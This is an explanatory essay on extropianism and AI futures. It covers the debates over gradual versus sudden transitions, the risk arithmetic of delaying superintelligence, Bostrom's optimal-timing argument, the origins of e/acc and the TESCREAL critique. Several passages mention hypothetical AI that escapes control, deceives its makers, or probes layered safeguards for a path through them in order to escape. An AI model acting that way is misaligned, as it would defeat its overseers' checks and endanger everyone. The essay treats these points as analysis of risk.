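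On the Extropians list, Hal Finney (1998) wondered whether friction would be so gentle. He imagined laboratories producing ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people racing ahead, others hanging back and others trying to hold everything together. He called this "social shear" and remarked that shear strain often ends in catastrophe. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could carry out, and that growth had long been limited by how fast they could absorb change. He still thought that if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, the economy might double every two years, growing about thirtyfold in a decade.

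More also thought superintelligence would most likely come from joining humans and machines more closely, the merger that lets the Principles avoid choosing between persons and progress. A lone superintelligence would then face billions of enhanced people. Anders Sandberg's contribution to the debate gave some reason to expect enhancements to spread. Swedes still called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because hardly anyone but the rich had owned one in the 1980s, but by 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one. Sandberg was less sure that technology would always spread faster than it advanced, and asked whether one small group might come to dominate everyone else.

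Institutions may also adapt too slowly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world may have to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". The slow-moving organisations More describes delay the laws and safeguards meant to make AI safe, as well as its benefits.

### Vinge's reply and the evidence since

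Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he told More that a slow one "would be ever so much safer" and that he hoped for it. The most dangerous case he could think of was a sudden leap during an arms race, in which two states were each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win, and took growing risks in the final hours. He thought this might cause extinction. More's frictions offer little protection here, because a government that fears defeat will try to remove them.

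Vinge also thought programmers' methods would show whether the Singularity was coming. If they kept designing large systems by ordinary engineering, he expected the complexity to become unmanageable and progress to stall. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described as animals. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, had their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, just within Vinge's fifteen years. This supports his view that superhuman machines were on their way, which More had not denied, but is weak evidence about how suddenly they would arrive.

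In August 2025 More published *The Non-Singular Singularity*, in which he separated three ideas that people often run together: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict anything. He asked whether people could keep the first and avoid the other two. One reader doubted that change was accelerating, since American productivity had grown by 110% between 1950 and 1985 (about 2.1% a year) but only 79% between 1985 and 2020 (about 1.7% a year). Someone, apparently More, replied, agreeing that the economy showed no trend towards faster growth and that AI had given "no sign" of changing this so far. He added that many believers in the Singularity expect a break in the trend, which past figures can't rule out.

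An explosion would also be slow to show up in national productivity figures, because AI could speed up research inside a company, where More's frictions are weakest, long before the wider economy changed. But a single doubling of the pace of research would fit what More called a surge. An explosion would require further doublings at shorter and shorter intervals, which happen when each improvement is no harder than the last.

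### Who has to prove what?

More concluded from slow change that people should deal with the dangers while moving forward. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in *Wired* magazine that humanity give up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because machines or organisms that copy themselves could escape control. More replied that year with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He argued that a ban could not work worldwide, and that it would be wrong to try, because the same technologies could relieve disease and ageing. These objections are slightly in tension, since a ban that researchers everywhere ignored wouldn't delay the cures. They fit together best if a ban stops careful researchers but not careless ones, which is a real possibility.

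More turned this attitude into a general rule in 2004 with the proactionary principle. It begins by declaring that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, under which, as he saw it, regulators block an innovation until somebody proves it safe. More puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction. His main rules are:

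- Judge risks by the available science and not by popular fears.
- Count what people lose through a restriction, including benefits they never get to see.
- Treat risks from technology on the same basis as natural ones.
- Deal with known threats to health before hypothetical ones.
- Keep any restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm, and review it later.

For most inventions this is reasonable. A new drug that harms a few patients may save many others, and doctors can withdraw it. The rules conflict when applied to superintelligence. Ageing is a known threat and extinction by AI is a hypothetical one, so the rule about known threats favours going ahead. But a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, more than die worldwide in a year, so the rule about proportion could justify a severe restriction. Reviewing decisions also works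 better for a pause, which people can lift, than for launching a machine they might be unable to switch off.

### Should the risks be multiplied or added?

More applied the principle to AI in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. That June, the futurist David Wood (2023) objected in *The rise of AI* that More seemed to offer only two options, to stop or to hurry. Wood compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley across a dangerous river. They can look for a better crossing or build a bridge, instead of turning back or jumping in.

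Wood's more important objection concerned probability. More had quoted the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions that must all hold for an AI to cause a catastrophe. The AI must have real intelligence, pursue goals, be able to act in the world, escape control, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. If each condition has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all eight is one in 256, or about 0.4%.

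The result depends heavily on the inputs. If each of the eight has an 80% probability, the combined chance is 17%, and at 90% each it is 43%. The eight are also not independent, since an AI that deceives its makers is harder to control. Some may be unnecessary, because several AIs could do as much harm as a single one.

Wood argued that people should add probabilities, because there are many separate routes to disaster. Criminals might hack an AI, its designers might make a mistake, it might meet a situation they hadn't foreseen, or it might interact badly with other AIs. Adding the probabilities of independent routes overstates the total risk, but only slightly when each risk is small. Five routes with a 0.4% chance each give a total of nearly 2%. Wood's addition is compatible with More's multiplication, because the chance of each route is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and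 the total risk is roughly the sum over all the routes. More's multiplication was a mistake only if he treated the chance of one route as the total risk.

More replied three days later that this point had made him reflect the most. He had been uneasy about multiplying, and said that his essay had explained the method but then only listed obstacles to disaster, without calculating a product. He agreed that adding "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks. But he still thought his approach was mostly right for the scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone, and he promised to clarify the distinction. This does not fully answer the objection, because there may be several routes to that scenario too.

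They disagreed more about regulation. Wood wanted regulators to tolerate errors that cause harm, from which people can learn, but prevent those that cause ruin, which nobody would survive. More denied that he opposed caution. He had proposed holding the makers and users of AI liable for damage, with product recalls and insurance, and noted that this would slow development compared with doing nothing. He objected to a central AI agency, which he expected to become either obstructive, like the American nuclear regulator, or subservient to the industry. Liability can deter ordinary harm very well, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

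### The price of a year

The strongest reason to hurry is ageing. About 55 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the eight billion alive. If a superintelligence would end these deaths, each year of delay means about 55 million more of them. On the person-centred reading, which counts only people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

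The exact condition is slightly easier to meet. Let d be the share of people who die during the year, p the risk if the launch happens now, and q the risk a year later. Someone alive today survives an immediate launch with probability 1 − p, and survives both the wait and a later launch with probability (1 − d)(1 − q). Waiting is better if the second probability is larger, so the risk must fall by more than (1 − p) × d/(1 − d).

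| Risk if launched now | Risk after a year must be below | Share of the risk that the year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32% | 68% |
| 5% | 4.35% | 13% |
| 20% | 19.45% | 3% |
| 50% | 49.66% | 0.7% |

To justify a year's delay, safety researchers would have to use that year to remove most of the danger if it is already small, but only about a thirtieth of it if it is one in five. People who disagree about delay may therefore agree about the value of lives and disagree only about the size of the risk.

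The same reasoning applies to longer delays. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed slowing AI research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If it would otherwise have arrived in 2030, the delay would lead to about 550 million more deaths, or 7% of people alive. With a starting risk of 20%, the extra decade would have to reduce the risk by about six percentage points to offset those deaths.

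The calculation assumes that a successful superintelligence would end all deaths at once, but accidents and violence might continue. *Removing the pressure to rush* (Wood, 2026) puts deaths from ageing alone at about 100,000 a day. Counting only those deaths lowers the loss from a year's delay to about 0.5%. The loss would be smaller still on More's gradualist view. If clinical trials and slow institutions are the main obstacle to a cure, delaying the AI by a year may delay the cure by only a few months.

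Researchers might also defeat ageing without a superintelligence. Wood, who works for a foundation that funds such research, thinks people tolerate reckless AI development partly because they have lost hope of any other cure. His foundation is testing eight treatments together on middle-aged mice, aiming to at least double their remaining lifespan. He has an obvious interest in the argument, since he ends it with an appeal for donations, and mice often respond to treatments that fail in people. But his logic is sound, because people lose less by waiting for safe AI with every year of life that ordinary medicine adds.

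The calculation also assumes that researchers will use the extra year well, which they might not, and the year has dangers of its own. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares how much a month's research reduces the danger of later development with the danger existing systems pose while a laboratory pauses. It also notes that the laboratory will have more computing power when it resumes, so it may then move faster than it would have before.

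### Bostrom's risky operation

In 1998, Nick Bostrom wanted to wait a year if it greatly improved everyone's chances. He has since made the case for not waiting very long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. The patient may wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

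Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who always faced the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old. If the launch kills everybody with probability x, it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so Bostrom also examines models in which additional years are worth less and less.

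He then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay depends on the starting risk and how fast it falls. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is zero for a starting risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and just over nine years for 50%. Very slow safety research favours launching early, because waiting achieves little, and very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary.

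These delays are probably too short, even on Bostrom's terms. His basic model sets mortality before the launch at 2.5% a year, so that people live another 40 years on average. That is more than three times the current death rate, because most people alive today will die later, when they are old. His formula amounts to launching when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is yearly mortality before the launch, m₁ is yearly mortality after it, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. With his figures and a tenth of the risk removed each year, that point is about 19%, so the wait from 20% is only eight months. With today's death rate, it is about 5.5%, and the wait grows to 12 years. Today's rate is too low for the later years, since a fixed group of people dies faster as it ages. The best delay is therefore somewhere between the two, but eight months is clearly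 too short.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy person in their early twenties has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the coming year, while an eighty-year-old has about a 5% chance. The older person would rationally accept a much greater risk from AI to avoid the same delay. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, who are often old, ill or poor, would favour an earlier launch.

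Bostrom's practical suggestion is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means that it may be best to hurry towards an AI capable enough to deploy and then pause, perhaps for months or a few years. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks and months after that point, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive research into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. But his own suggestion requires developers to stop just when they are close to the rewards and, as he admits, when the leader may be only a few months ahead.

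The mathematician Olle Häggström found the paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out consent and future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance of living to a thousand, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes that risk. Unlike a patient choosing her own operation, a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everybody. The objection about consent is especially serious for extropians, since More rejected coercion even for people's own good.

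Bostrom had said openly that he was considering only people who already exist. Discussing *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on LessWrong, he added that he would not endorse this view all things considered, though it might form part of a better one.

### If growth itself is what matters

On the process-centred reading, 55 million deaths matter only insofar as they slow the growth of extropy. If that growth can continue for a billion years, a year's delay loses roughly a billionth of it, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a permanent end by more than one in a billion. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2003 for anyone who counts all possible future people. Someone who cares only about the long-run process therefore has almost no reason to hurry, and the argument from ageing, though it sounds characteristic of the extropians, depends on caring about particular persons.

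On the process-centred reading, extropy could go on growing after a machine had replaced humanity, so safety research that only protected humans would gain nothing. Someone who holds this reading would instead fear a machine that stopped improving, or a war or permanent ban that prevented any successor. Depending on which of these seems most likely, the reading can justify almost endless patience or a race to build the machine before somebody bans it.

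### The reunion of January 2026

More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky argued about this online in January 2026. Mindplex published an account by a writer who calls himself a hardline supporter of AI and doesn't always record who said what. More described ageing as the extinction of every person now living and stressed the risk of not using AI to prevent it. The description is powerful, but it equates the deaths of all individuals with the end of humanity. Extinction, unlike ageing, would leave no children or grandchildren behind.

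Yudkowsky argued that nobody can inspect the inner workings of current language models, so nobody knows why they behave as they do. A superintelligence built in the same way, he argued, would kill everyone, even without hating people, because it would have another use for their atoms. He now considered his Friendly AI project a failure. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and said he would count the result as a success if humanity survived, even after a conventional war. His opponents replied that today's models may only be tools for building something more transparent.

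The others also favoured the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes. If four independent safeguards each miss one danger in ten, all four miss only one in ten thousand. Engineers rely on this to protect aircraft from accidents. But like the list of eight conditions, the calculation multiplies probabilities, and it fails if something looks for a path through all the holes, as a superintelligence that wanted to escape would. The safeguards are therefore more convincing against human error and weak AIs than against the superintelligence Yudkowsky fears.

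Someone also suggested that people could enhance their own brains and evolve together with AI, which had been More's hope since the 1990s. Yudkowsky was sceptical. Vita-More said that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades, and yet "We're not aligned". Mindplex's writer took this as a reason to accept some misalignment in machines too. The comparison is reassuring only as long as no party has the power to eliminate the others.

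### What could disappear without an accident

A gradual transition has its own danger, which Bostrom described in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined uploads and artificial minds that compete freely and copy themselves when they prosper. Minds that only work may outcompete minds that spend time on love, jokes, music or idle curiosity. If consciousness uses resources and gives no advantage, competition could eliminate consciousness too. The result would be a complex and highly intelligent civilisation containing nothing that we care about. Elsewhere Bostrom warns more modestly of a "gradual erosion" of things people value but neglect in the struggle for material gain, such as meaningful relationships.

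Even a very small disadvantage in growth can eventually leave a group with almost none of the total wealth. Suppose two groups of minds begin with equal wealth, and one grows by 10% a year while the other, which takes some time off, grows by 9%. After 500 years, the group that takes time off owns about 1% of the total. Nobody has launched a dangerous machine, and each year looks much like the one before, so the slow pace that More found reassuring gives nobody a reason to intervene.

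Bostrom thought that in some circumstances only global coordination could prevent this, by changing which kinds of minds prosper. That is close to the central control that More wanted to avoid. An extropian could reply that the group with a smaller share is still getting richer and, if others respect its property, can go on enjoying its music. This is a good answer while both groups have room to grow. When they reach the physical limits on growth, the harder-working group can expand only by acquiring what the other owns, and it will be able to offer a very high price.

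## How much did effective accelerationism take from extropianism?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that opposes limits on technology, especially AI. Max More thinks it grew partly out of extropianism and that its supporters don't admit this. Bostrom feared that free competition among minds might eliminate consciousness, but e/acc's founders expect competition to favour conscious minds and want to speed it up.

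### How it began

An account named Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) on Twitter in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several people replied asking what e/acc was. *Forbes* revealed in late 2023 that the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former Google engineer. His main collaborator used the name Bayeslord.

The two men told the story in an online discussion with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). They had met in Twitter's audio rooms, where five to twenty people discussed the meaning of life at three or four in the morning. Both disliked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the dangers of AI seriously. Verdon said they decided to "troll" its members, and he thought a user called Zesty had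 come up with the name.

Verdon also had a more personal reason. As a physicist, he had been troubled that the heat death of the universe seemed to make everything pointless, and he recovered by studying the forces that had produced life and intelligence. He knew talented people who had become depressed about the future after reading about the dangers of AI, and had heard of suicides. He wanted a culture that would spread optimism and encourage people to build things.

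Bayeslord was more worried about politics. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* discussed how a civilisation might survive inventions that let small groups destroy it. Bayeslord loosely summarised Bostrom's remedy as a world government with predictive policing and surveillance of everybody. After the pandemic, Bayeslord found such a government more plausible, and he did not want to live under one.

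### From heat to capitalism

The movement's founders set out its argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published on 10 July 2022. They begin with "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself into forms that absorb more of that energy and release it as heat. They conclude that the universe favours matter that captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. A form that copies itself does this faster, so they regard evolution as a special case of the same process.

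Evolution needs many generations to fit an animal to a new food supply, but an intelligent animal can find one in an afternoon. Verdon and Bayeslord think that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale and organisation, and that groups of conscious agents, such as companies and states, then form "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. They call capitalism a form of intelligence because markets move resources towards the groups most useful to civilisation as a whole.

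The founders want to help this process along, which they call following the "will of the universe". It should lead to larger and smarter civilisations that gather energy on ever greater scales. They have "no particular allegiance" to biological life as the carrier of intelligence, and expect that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. They compare insisting on a human form to the old belief that the Earth is at the centre of everything. They add that we would not exist if every species among our ancestors had feared what might branch off from it.

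The story resembles More's 1996 account of evolution, but Verdon and Bayeslord go further by claiming that a law of physics supports their view.

### Does physics take sides?

The theorem they cite compares the probability of a process with that of its reverse. In its simplest form, a process that releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as probable as its reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A molecular change that releases heat equal to 10kT is therefore about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. This explains why the processes in living things, which release a lot of heat, rarely reverse.

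A process that releases more heat won't necessarily happen instead of one that releases less. A log in a shed would release plenty of heat if it burned, but it can lie there for decades because nothing sets it alight. Whether matter settles into forms that absorb more energy depends on the paths available to it, and no general law of physics guarantees that those paths lead to smarter companies.

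Even a firm promise would not settle what people should want. One reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the will of the universe is for her body to feed younger organisms. The founders could reply that they favour curing her because they want to expand life. But that preference would be their own, since the universe contains both tumours and doctors.

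The same difficulty affects their measure of success. The Sun turns free energy into entropy about twenty trillion times as fast as humanity does. If the conversion itself were the goal, nothing people have built so far would matter much, so Verdon and Bayeslord must add that the energy should serve a growing and intelligent civilisation. Many people would share that value, but it is still one that Verdon and Bayeslord have chosen. Max More was more careful in 2003, when he wrote that extropy was a metaphor and not a real force.

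Nobody would need to campaign for the outcome if the laws of nature made it certain, and they don't make it certain if regulators can prevent it. The founders can claim at most that they are pushing in the direction things tend to go anyway.

They take their case for variety from biology instead. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose half the companies in one economy grow by 10% a year and half don't grow at all, while every company in another economy grows by 5%. Both economies start out growing at 5%. After twenty years the fast companies make up 87% of the first economy, which is now growing at nearly 9%, while the second is still growing at 5%.

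This is a good reason to let companies try different things. Verdon admitted in the discussion with Andreessen that more variety brings more potential for harm as well as benefit. He argued that during the pandemic, American states with different policies found a good compromise sooner than China did with a single policy. But the states could learn from each other because a mistake in one did not destroy the others. An AI that killed everybody would leave no one to learn from it. Wood pressed More on this distinction between error and ruin.

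### Point by point

The table compares the Principles with the founding notes of e/acc.

| | The Principles | Jezos and bayeslord | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Look for solutions and don't rely on faith | Have faith in the process of adaptation, and speed it up | Partly |
| Markets | Central in version 2.6, optional from 3.0 | Capitalism is a form of intelligence | Yes, with 2.6 |
| Space | Life spreads beyond the Earth | Most free energy lies beyond the solar system | Yes |
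| Individual life extension | An "unlimited", later "open-ended", lifespan | Nothing | Missing |
| Self-direction | People run their own lives, and coercion is wrong | Freedom to experiment keeps civilisation adaptable | Partly |
| Human survival | People become posthuman | Intelligence moves to other materials | Changed |
| Support from physics | Extropy is a metaphor (3.11) | Thermodynamics favours the goal | New |

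The two movements are less alike in their optimism than their tone suggests. Verdon and Bayeslord describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", whereas Dynamic Optimism excluded faith that things will turn out well. But Verdon also praised building and hard work, so in practice an e/acc supporter may behave much as More wanted.

E/acc resembles extropianism very closely on markets. Like Hayek, whom they don't mention, the founders of e/acc distrust planners. They write that a controller at the top has incomplete information, uses models too simple for a chaotic system, and may be corrupt. In 1998 More stopped requiring Extropians to believe in markets. E/acc makes capitalism part of its account of life itself, so it is closer to the libertarians who felt he had betrayed them.

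The main extropian concern missing from effective accelerationism's founding notes is the fate of individual people. The notes contain nothing about ageing, cryonics or the survival of a particular mind. Verdon and Bayeslord do want life to become independent of its material, which sounds like uploading, but their stated purpose is to preserve life and intelligence as a "special state of matter". That could be achieved without uploading any living person. The notes also contain no programme of self-improvement to match the extropian principle of Self-Transformation.

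The founders also differ from More in valuing freedom because it helps civilisation adapt. On that argument, somebody who showed that a dictatorship grew faster would have a strong case for dictatorship. The founders deny that this could happen over long periods, and they may be right, but More's rule against coercing people for the "good of the whole" applies either way. Bayeslord's remark that he did not want to live in a panopticon is closer to More's rule than to the argument he had published.

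Transhumanists such as More, who hoped for uploading, were quite willing to leave biology behind, though they mostly wanted to survive the change themselves. Verdon and Bayeslord are therefore mistaken when they write that e/acc differs from transhumanism in not being attached to biology.

The movements also differed in how they treated criticism. Max More rewrote version 3.0 of the Principles in response to list members' objections. Bayeslord said he and Verdon had been too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals, so they posted their principles and let sympathetic readers recognise them. They found that critics had less to attack when their position was hard to define. This probably helped the label to spread, but it also meant that critics challenged weak steps in the argument less before thousands of people adopted it.

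### Influence and resemblance

Much of this likeness could have arisen without any borrowing. Programmers and physicists who admire markets, dislike regulators and read about evolution may reach similar conclusions, whether in 1990 or 2022. For example, Andreessen complained in the discussion that the precautionary principle gives moral credit to people who block progress. Max More made the same complaint in 2004, but so have many economists and industrialists.

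The best evidence of a direct link is the name of Verdon's company, Extropic, which builds computing hardware for AI. Sandberg wrote about extropic systems in 1997, and More defined "extropic" in 2003. The word also suits the company's technology, because its plans rely on the thermodynamics of systems with energy flowing through them. The name is good evidence that Verdon knew the term, but it doesn't show how much of the Principles he had read. He also told Andreessen's audience that he had a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent" before e/acc began. That remark places him in the wider transhumanist tradition but doesn't mention the Extropians.

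The founders do acknowledge a debt to Nick Land. In a footnote, they credit his founding text for accelerationism with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence. In the 1990s, Land belonged to a group at the University of Warwick that developed what Ecstatic Integration calls "a nihilist version of Californian Extropianism". The group wanted technology and capital to accelerate beyond the human, and Land had little interest in liberating individuals. This may be where e/acc got its enthusiasm for a process that leaves persons out. If Ecstatic Integration is right about the resemblance, some extropian themes may have reached Verdon through Warwick, but a resemblance between Land and More doesn't prove that one learned from the other.

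Former Extropians also influenced e/acc by giving it something to oppose. Bostrom's paper alarmed Bayeslord, and Verdon blamed his friends' despair partly on their reading too much Yudkowsky. More regards e/acc as an heir of extropianism, but it began partly as a reaction against Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two of the best-known members of the Extropians list.

### What More and Prisco made of it

On 29 October 2024, More published an essay on e/acc on the Biostasis Technologies blog. In his summary, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he wrote that e/acc has "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and in several writers who looked forward to the Singularity. The economics writer Noah Smith had also remarked on the movement's "extropian enthusiasm". More surveyed the varieties of accelerationism, pointed out errors in what e/acc's founders say about transhumanism, and criticised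 the instruction to follow the will of the universe. He still concluded that e/acc was "more right than wrong".

The founding notes credit Land, England and Fisher but not More, so "unacknowledged" is accurate. "Roots" is harder to establish, for the reasons above. More's verdict makes sense if he was judging e/acc by the actions it recommends. He too wants faster technology and dislikes central control, and he can do so without accepting e/acc's cosmic justification.

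He also proposed "long/acc" (longevity accelerationism), a version that makes life extension central, a goal the founding notes leave out. This goal would change how an accelerationist chooses between projects. Someone who wants civilisation to capture more energy might put a billion dollars into power stations and data centres, while a supporter of long/acc would ask which investment keeps more people alive.

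The writer Giulio Prisco, who had called himself an extropian since the 1990s, was more favorable to e/acc. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), he wrote that it gave him "similar vibes" to the philosophy that had thrilled him back then. He had looked for reasons not to adopt the label and had so far found none. Although e/acc was mostly about AI at the time, he thought it was really about everything the old mailing lists had discussed, including biotechnology, uploading and space.

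Prisco accepted two of the founders' most contentious claims, that people should align themselves with the will of the universe and that they will eventually have to leave biology behind. But he suspected that explaining life and consciousness will take new physical laws, perhaps very different from today's. He also wanted humans to settle the solar system this century, to keep the spirit alive. His welcome shows that a committed Extropian could recognise his own hopes in e/acc, though other Extropians might have felt differently. It is not evidence that Verdon took those hopes from him.

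### Growth with or without people

In its founding text, e/acc openly adopts the process-centred view that the Principles had mixed with individualism. On this view, we should serve the growth of civilisation and intelligence, and people matter as its present carriers. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay about critics who group such movements together, defines extropianism as the belief that we should settle space and "create or become" posthuman minds. More's Principles were mostly about becoming posthuman ourselves, whereas a supporter of e/acc can be satisfied if we only create posthuman minds.

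Verdon's later remarks are consistent with what he wrote in 2022. According to Mother Jones, he dismissed charity as a waste because, unlike a corporation, it is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism". But a charity that cures a blind woman has done something valuable even if it never grows, and by Verdon's standard her recovery counts only through what she later contributes. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes him taunting AI developers who wanted a god in the human image and saying that e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". He likes to provoke, so that line may exaggerate his view.

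Defenders of e/acc answer that growth keeps people alive. Anton, a participant in the 2023 discussion, pointed out that most humans had lived in misery, with starvation and death in childbirth, until technology changed this, and said that most of those listening were alive because of technology. Andreessen added that the main problem since the 1970s had been too little change. He argued that when an economy stops growing, people can get more only by taking it from one another, and politics turns ugly. Verdon thought that those who want to slow technology also want to control it, since slow and uniform things are easier to control.

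This defence is strong about the past, and it values growth for what it does for people. If growth is good because it feeds people and keeps them free, growth that stopped doing so would no longer be good. For two centuries economies have needed people as workers and customers, so growth has usually benefited many of them. Machines that did all the work and owned the proceeds would break this link between growth and human benefit. An e/acc supporter who cares about people would then want to slow down, while one who follows the will of the universe would not.

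The worry about control is more robust because it applies even if AI is dangerous. A government or company that alone controls the most capable machines could abuse everyone else, whatever its reasons for taking control. Verdon's discussion with Reason was partly about decentralising AI, including the idea of a "Second Amendment for AI", analogous to the American right to bear arms. But spreading a technology widely protects people only if its owners can defend themselves with it, and it increases the danger if attacking is much easier than defending.

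According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Verdon did not think AI would kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. This account is second-hand, and the reasoning as reported has a gap, since an outcome can make the world worse and still happen. The founding notes fill the gap with the claim that unconscious intelligences will lose to conscious ones, but they offer no evidence for it. Even if the claim is true, the surviving conscious intelligences could all be machines, with every human dead.

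The same commenter thought the real disagreement was about whether markets make their products serve people. A company whose AI harms its customers will normally lose them to a competitor, which gives it a real incentive to avoid harming them. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, and it fails when the harm comes all at once.

### Where they stand in 2026

Four years after the founding notes, thermodynamics is still part of how Verdon presents e/acc. In July 2026 the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him and the makers of the documentary *Machine God* on the podcast Manifold. The episode, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, has a chapter headed "Accelerate or Die", nearly 23 minutes on the physics behind the movement, and a closing debate about whether to pause AI.

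Max More now expects less from the near future. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco reports that More doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing soon. This broadly fits long/acc, because starting earlier is worth more if a cure for ageing is likely to take longer. It also explains why he calls biostasis "Plan A" for people of his generation, who may not live to see the cure.

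Prisco has moved the other way. He used to find the 1990s timelines unrealistic, but progress in AI has made him much more hopeful about all the technologies on the old list. He no longer feels comfortable with the word "transhumanist". In 2023 he thought he might start calling himself an e/acc, but he now prefers "Extropian".

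## Are critics right that extropianism leads to replacing humanity?

Prisco likes to be called an Extropian, but some critics associate the word with a plan to eliminate human beings. The best-known version of this charge comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman machines within decades, and cosmists hold much the same views as Extropians. Rationalists try to reason better, and longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the far future.

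Gebru and Torres write about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual task. In their abstract, on DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace much of the motive for building it to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Torres made a stronger claim about influence in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, writing that the TESCREAL bundle "sparked the race to build AGI in the first place". In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) then argued that part of this tradition is heading towards human extinction.

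In the strongest version of their argument, critics say extropians taught that nobody owes loyalty to human nature, that a mind matters regardless of what it is made of, and that humanity is a passing stage. They add that people who absorbed these beliefs went on to found, fund or advise AI companies, which are trying to build machines that can do everything people do. Some of the builders would be content for the machines to take over, and nobody has asked the other eight billion of us whether we agree.

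Critics claim that extropians founded or inspired today's AI efforts, that the extropian ideal requires humans to cease to exist, and that extropians would accept this outcome against people's will. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### Did extropians start the race?

According to Globaia's summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to extropianism and related ideologies, and not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views the paper describes.

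The best evidence of influence comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Gleiberman traces effective altruism's work on AI to an online subculture that formed in the mid-2000s around Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Pearce, Hanson and Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson had all argued about superintelligence on the Extropians list.

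By the time OpenAI began in 2015, however, Yudkowsky had been warning about the danger of superintelligence for more than a decade. He probably did help inspire the race to build it, partly because warning that a machine could become all-powerful also gives ambitious people the idea of building one. But he hardly wanted humanity replaced.

Minsky, Moravec and Good were all writing about intelligent machines before the Extropy Institute existed, so extropians did not found the field of AI. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published their best-known paper on training neural networks in 1986, two years before the first issue of *Extropy*. Companies also want machines that can do office work because customers will pay for them. The claim that the TESCREAL movements "sparked" the AI race is probably false if it means that nobody would have raced without them. It is more plausible that they made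 the race start earlier and gave it grander aims.

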